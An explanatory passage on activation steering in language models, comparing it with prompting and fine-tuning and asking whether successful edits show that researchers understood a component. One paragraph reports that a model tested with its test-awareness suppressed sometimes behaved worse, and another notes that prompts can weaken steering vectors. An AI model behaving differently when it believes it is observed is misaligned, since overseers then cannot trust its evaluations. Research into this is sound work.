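*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap depends on how specific the goal is. This benchmark sets goals for personality, sentiment and features of language at three levels of specificity. For example, a model might have to express autonomy, express it by describing its decisions as its own, or use the word "self-authored". The table gives average scores out of 4 for Gemma 2 9B, again combining the target, the instruction and fluency.

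| Method | Broad goal | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering did as well as prompting on broad goals and slightly worse on how the goal was expressed. The difference-in-means vector almost never produced the exact wording. A vector can make a group of related words more likely without ensuring that a particular one appears. Xu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

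These results help reconcile *AxBench* with the many papers that report successful steering. A steering vector may work well for a developer who wants a warmer tone, but a prompt is better for producing a fixed phrase. All three models date from 2024, though, and prompting may have a larger lead on newer models that follow instructions better.

Fine-tuning has a smaller advantage on some tasks. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can judge an argument's logic without being swayed by how believable its conclusion is. On a score that penalises this bias, Qwen 2.5 7B got 95.0 in English with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did better in languages with little training data (70.1 to 65.3), but steering did slightly better in widely used languages (85.4 to 84.6).

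Because steering was meant to suppress the content of an argument, it also suppressed factual knowledge, and scores on knowledge tests fell sharply as the steering strength rose. Scores on formal logic often fell less. Fluency was largely intact at the best strengths, between about 0.4 and 0.6, but got much worse at 0.8 and above.

### Learning from what a prompt does

Two newer methods are designed to close the gap by making steering respond to the input more as a prompt does. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate a new steering vector for each request, using about 16,000 steering instructions from *AxBench*. They built this network from a copy of the steered model with some of its later layers removed. It takes an instruction such as "use C++ syntax", along with the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, and produces a vector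 to add at layer 20.

| | 2B, familiar instructions | 2B, new instructions | 9B, familiar instructions | 9B, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| HyperSteer | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| HyperSteer without the user's prompt | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

HyperSteer matched prompting only on steering instructions it had seen in training, although the users' prompts were new. On new instructions, it scored 14% to 20% lower but still beat ReFT-r1, which needs separate training for each concept. The last row shows the effect of removing access to the user's prompt. The network then has to produce a single vector to cover every prompt, and its scores on new instructions fall by about a third.

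Training HyperSteer takes far more computation than training a single vector, so it makes most sense for a developer who needs thousands of different edits. Its scores on new instructions kept rising with more training data, but each further gain of the same size required several times as many training instructions.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They had a model write an answer with a steering prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without that prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's effect. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas static steering pushes every token equally.

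Their method estimates the right push for each token:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

If w·h + b is 2, the edit adds 2αv to the model's activations, and if it is −1, the edit adds nothing. This resembles the gates in earlier sections, but Heyman and Vandeputte train w, b and v to reproduce the activations that the steering prompt would have caused. They can also leave out answers where the prompt failed, so the edit may work better than the prompt it imitates.

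On three benchmarks, this method outperformed existing steering methods, especially when the text had to stay coherent. It also compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on steering personas. One version trains the edit to make the desired answer more likely, without requiring the activations to match those produced by a prompt. This version worked better for some behaviours, so matching a prompt's activations closely isn't always the best approach.

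### When steering could still be the better choice

Steering may be useful when someone could override a prompt. A model may stop following its system prompt or follow a conflicting instruction from the user. A steering vector isn't part of the text, so a user can't simply tell the model to ignore it. But text in the prompt can still interfere with steering. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, a new role in the prompt weakened a vector's effect, and in experiments by Goyal and Daumé, distracting texts caused large errors. The main *AxBench* comparison uses ordinary instructions, so it doesn't show which method works better when a user tries to override it.

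Steering also suits cases where an effect needs fine adjustment. A developer can raise the steering strength α from 1.0 to 1.1, while prompts allow only rough steps such as "slightly formal" and "very formal". However, the useful range of strengths can be narrow, and in *AxBench* the models always followed instructions less well as the strength rose.

A third reason to use steering is that a vector is quick to build and easy to remove. Fine-tuning is slower and can accidentally weaken safeguards from earlier training. Training only a vector or a few heads is a compromise between steering and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may be worth the extra time and risk for a permanent change that has to work on many kinds of input.

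Laboratories can also use steering to test a model, even if they don't use steering in the product. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic describes suppressing internal representations linked to the model's awareness of being tested, to see whether the model behaved worse when it was less aware of the test. In some cases it did. Side effects matter here too, because an edit that damages the model could also make it misbehave.

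Steering in a released product has to meet a higher standard because it affects every user and has to work on untested inputs. A public example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic made it available briefly in May 2024 as a research demonstration.

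## Does controlling a component show that it was understood?

Researchers also use successful edits as evidence about how a model works. They say that a component does X, edit it, see X change as predicted, and conclude that their account was right. But the edit could have worked for other reasons:

- **General disturbance:** any edit of the same size might have changed the behaviour.
- **Wording:** the edit might make certain words or answer letters more likely without changing the judgement behind them.
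- **A different route:** the edit might produce the predicted output through a part of the model that doesn't normally do the job.

The hardest misleading result to notice comes from an edit that changes the output through a part of the activation the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model stores a number x in the first and third places of an activation, leaves the second place at 0, and computes its output as the third number plus twice the second. When x is 5, the activation is (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. When x is 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. A researcher guesses that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries x, and replaces the part of (5, 0, 5) along that direction with the corresponding part of (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, −2, 5), so the output is 5 − 4 = 1, as the guess predicts. But the model doesn't normally use this direction to compute its output, because the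 output doesn't depend on the first number and the second is always 0 in normal use. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, cite work by Makelov and co-workers showing that swapping part of an activation can mislead researchers in this way.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference on facts. They located 652 facts in GPT-J by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The fact seems to be stored in the layers where restoring the activations recovers most of that probability.

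They then used an editing method called ROME to rewrite a feed-forward matrix in one layer, so that the model would, for example, place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

If models are easiest to edit where they store a fact, editing scores should be highest at the layers identified by tracing. The correlation between tracing results and editing scores was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

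Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in these tests, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but not where an edit can best override it.

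### Random heads can work too

Wang and Veitch reached a similar conclusion about attention heads. They repeated inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of the heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. With the standard shift, intervening on the 16 heads with the best probes worked much better than intervening on random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

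They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to training all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited alone, five worked as well as the full set, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The first comparison was probably misleading because the standard push comes from the same activations as the probes, so it is weak on heads whose probes are inaccurate.

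This result shows that a random-head control is only as good as the edit applied to the random heads. Heads may still differ in how much they matter in normal use, because a trained edit can use a head in ways the model itself never does.

### Edits aimed at the lookup step

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to how it localises facts. Tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that turn a fact into an answer in a particular format. They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact, by training probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then trained only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to give some athletes the wrong sport.

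These edits also worked on multiple-choice questions, where the new answer appeared over 40% more often than with other ways of choosing components. They were also harder to undo. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered about 20% of the facts about the other half, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by tracing. Editing random feed-forward blocks worked less well than editing the lookup layers, so the choice of layers mattered. The advantage mostly disappeared when the goal was to change the sport of every player in one sport.

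More recent work also gives mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing closely matched the best layers to edit in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but not in another (0.33). Researchers usually don't know where a fact is stored, and *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store the facts before training on them. But in a similar controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) found that even identifying the right location didn't predict which edit would remove the knowledge better. Trying a weak edit first may be a more practical guide. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), the response to a small intervention predicted later selective control much better than localisation did.

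### Vectors whose content nobody can read

Some directions are readable but give no control, as in the reasoning-distilled Llama model. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the opposite: function vectors can steer a model even when they cannot be decoded. The paper tested 12 short tasks, such as giving antonyms and capitals, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt.

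Every task had eight prompt templates, ranging from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =". Vectors made with one template usually worked on the others. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% with the original template and 74.4% with the others. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Vectors transferred about as well between different styles of template as within one style, so they don't seem to depend on the wording of the prompt.

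Nadaf then checked whether the right answer was readable in the unsteered model by applying the model's last matrix to its earlier activations, as Billa did to predict where steering would work. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring words more than 10% of the time at some layer, and counted steering as working if its accuracy was above 10%. The table shows the 72 combinations of task and model.

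| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

In the most striking of the ten cases, steering made the Llama base model name capitals with 88% accuracy, but the right capital was among the top ten words at most 5.6% of the time. A small neural network trained on the activations could still find the information in this case and four others, but no method worked in the remaining five.

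The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. A steered answer counted as right if it appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, but the readability test counted only the next token. At the last layer, this test is the same as the model's own next-token prediction, so a steered model that begins with the right capital should score well there. The steered Llama model never scored above 7.8% on capitals, so its answers may often have started with some other token.

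The vectors were also unreadable. Even when steering was over 90% accurate, the words a vector most directly promoted were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "oman". Nadaf infers that the vectors encode an instruction, such as "give the capital", which later layers carry out. The effect inside the models varied. Steering raised the readability of object colours from 1.2% to 91.8% in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, but barely changed readability in the seven mismatched cases from Llama and Gemma. Equally successful steering can therefore work in different ways, so success alone doesn't show how it worked.

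### Steering compared with natural changes

If a steering vector works by putting the model into the state it would normally use for a task, then copying that state from a normal run should work as well. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with function vectors for forming the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They started from prompts with shuffled examples, as Todd and colleagues had, and compared five interventions at the last token:

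1. Copy the activation from the intact prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.
2. Copy it at the chosen layer only.
3. Add the function vector at its usual strength.
4. Add the function vector after shrinking it to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts.
5. Add other directions with the same length as the full-strength vector.

The first intervention restores the prediction the model makes from the intact prompt, so it serves as the reference. The table gives the average gain in the right answer's log probability relative to an alternative's, as a share of the reference gain, on 64 new prompts for each model.

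| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Other directions, same length | 0.18 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |

The function vector worked only when it was 77 times the size of a typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, three other directions built from the prompts or from another task did at least as well as the right vector, which suggests that the vector disturbed the model in a fairly general way. In Llama, only the right vector had much effect.

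Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering need not recreate the model's natural activation at that layer. This conclusion is narrow, since they tested one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, and the natural state may span several layers or tokens. A single copied activation could also fail because later layers still receive information from the shuffled examples. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports a similar result for models choosing between equally valid numbers. On average, copying an activation recorded under a different instruction transferred little of the change in output, though some individual copies had large effects in either direction.

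### Does the vector move the concept or the letter?

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge behaviour in context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. When they built the steering vectors, answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from taboo to expected therefore also points from the letter A to the letter C.

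To test whether the vector moves the judgement or just the letters, they kept it fixed and relabelled the options, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The vector should now favour A over B if it moves the judgement, but should still favour C over A, pushing the model away from "expected", if it moves the letters. The table shows how far steering moved the log-probability gap between the target and the starting answer, averaged over four models and three pairs of labels. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

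| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Effect following the letters | Effect following the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The other rows show that most of the large gain seen with the original labels followed the letters. Confusion about the new labels doesn't explain this, because the pattern held on questions that the unsteered models answered correctly under all six labellings. Steering selected attention heads instead of the residual stream gave the same pattern in three models. A researcher who tested only the original labels might conclude that the vector controls social judgement.

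The result did not hold in every test. In a fuller test that also changed the letters and order of the options, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letters. In another dataset, where models judged actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under every relabelling. Gao and colleagues made the problem more likely by using one fixed labelling to build each vector. Varying the letters, as Tan and colleagues did, should reduce it.

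Multiple-choice scores can also hide a real effect. When Gao and colleagues tested the original contrastive activation addition vectors on Llama 2, the sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic even though it slightly lowered the multiple-choice score. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score without increasing refusals in written answers.

A vector can also accidentally follow things other than letters. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B. It favoured whichever answer the model already considered more likely, whether or not it was correct. On a test where the model is usually right, such a vector would appear to control truthfulness.

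### When success does count as evidence

How strongly a successful edit supports an account of a component depends on how often the edit would succeed if the account were wrong. Suppose the account has a 50% chance of being right, and the edit would succeed 90% of the time if it is. A success raises that chance to only 53% if edits to random heads succeed 80% of the time, but to 95% if they succeed 5% of the time.

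Matched controls are evidence that a component was understood. In Basile and colleagues' experiment, flipping random heads in the same layers did little to reduce toxicity, and in Llama, other directions of the same length had little effect. Correct predictions on new kinds of input are also evidence. For example, the lookup edits also worked on multiple-choice questions.

In the best example, Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of part of the state, without changing the written text. This is a good test because the correct answer after the edit depends on the next move. Suppose a model is keeping count, and an edit changes its internal count from 4 to 7. The model should then write 9 if the next move is "add 2" and 4 if it is "subtract 3". An edit that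 merely promotes the answer 9 would give 9 both times.

The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the move, the model's answer changed to match. Copying a single natural activation worked as well as using an average. Judged by outputs alone, a function vector would have looked much like the state edit. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time in the first version, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the state.

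### Tests for a mechanism

Together, these studies suggest what researchers should check before they say that an edit controlled a mechanism and not just an output:

| Test | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Compare with random heads or directions in the same layers, with an equally well-tuned edit for each | General disturbance, or a location that is one of many |
| Remove the component and see whether the behaviour weakens | A route that the model doesn't normally use |
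| Copy natural activations, or keep the edit to a natural size | A push far outside the model's normal range |
| Relabel the options, change the format and ask for written answers | A preference for certain letters or words |
| Measure related behaviours that should stay the same | A broad change in the model |
| Change the next step and predict each result in advance | An edit that only supplies an answer |

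No single test can show that a component was understood. Removing a component may have little effect because other parts compensate, and copying one natural activation may fail because the model spreads the information over several layers. The edit to the state-tracking model did better than random edits, and it also worked with natural activations and when the next step changed. But the task was small and artificial, and the model was trained to write down every state, which probably made the mechanism much easier to find than those behind honesty or refusal.
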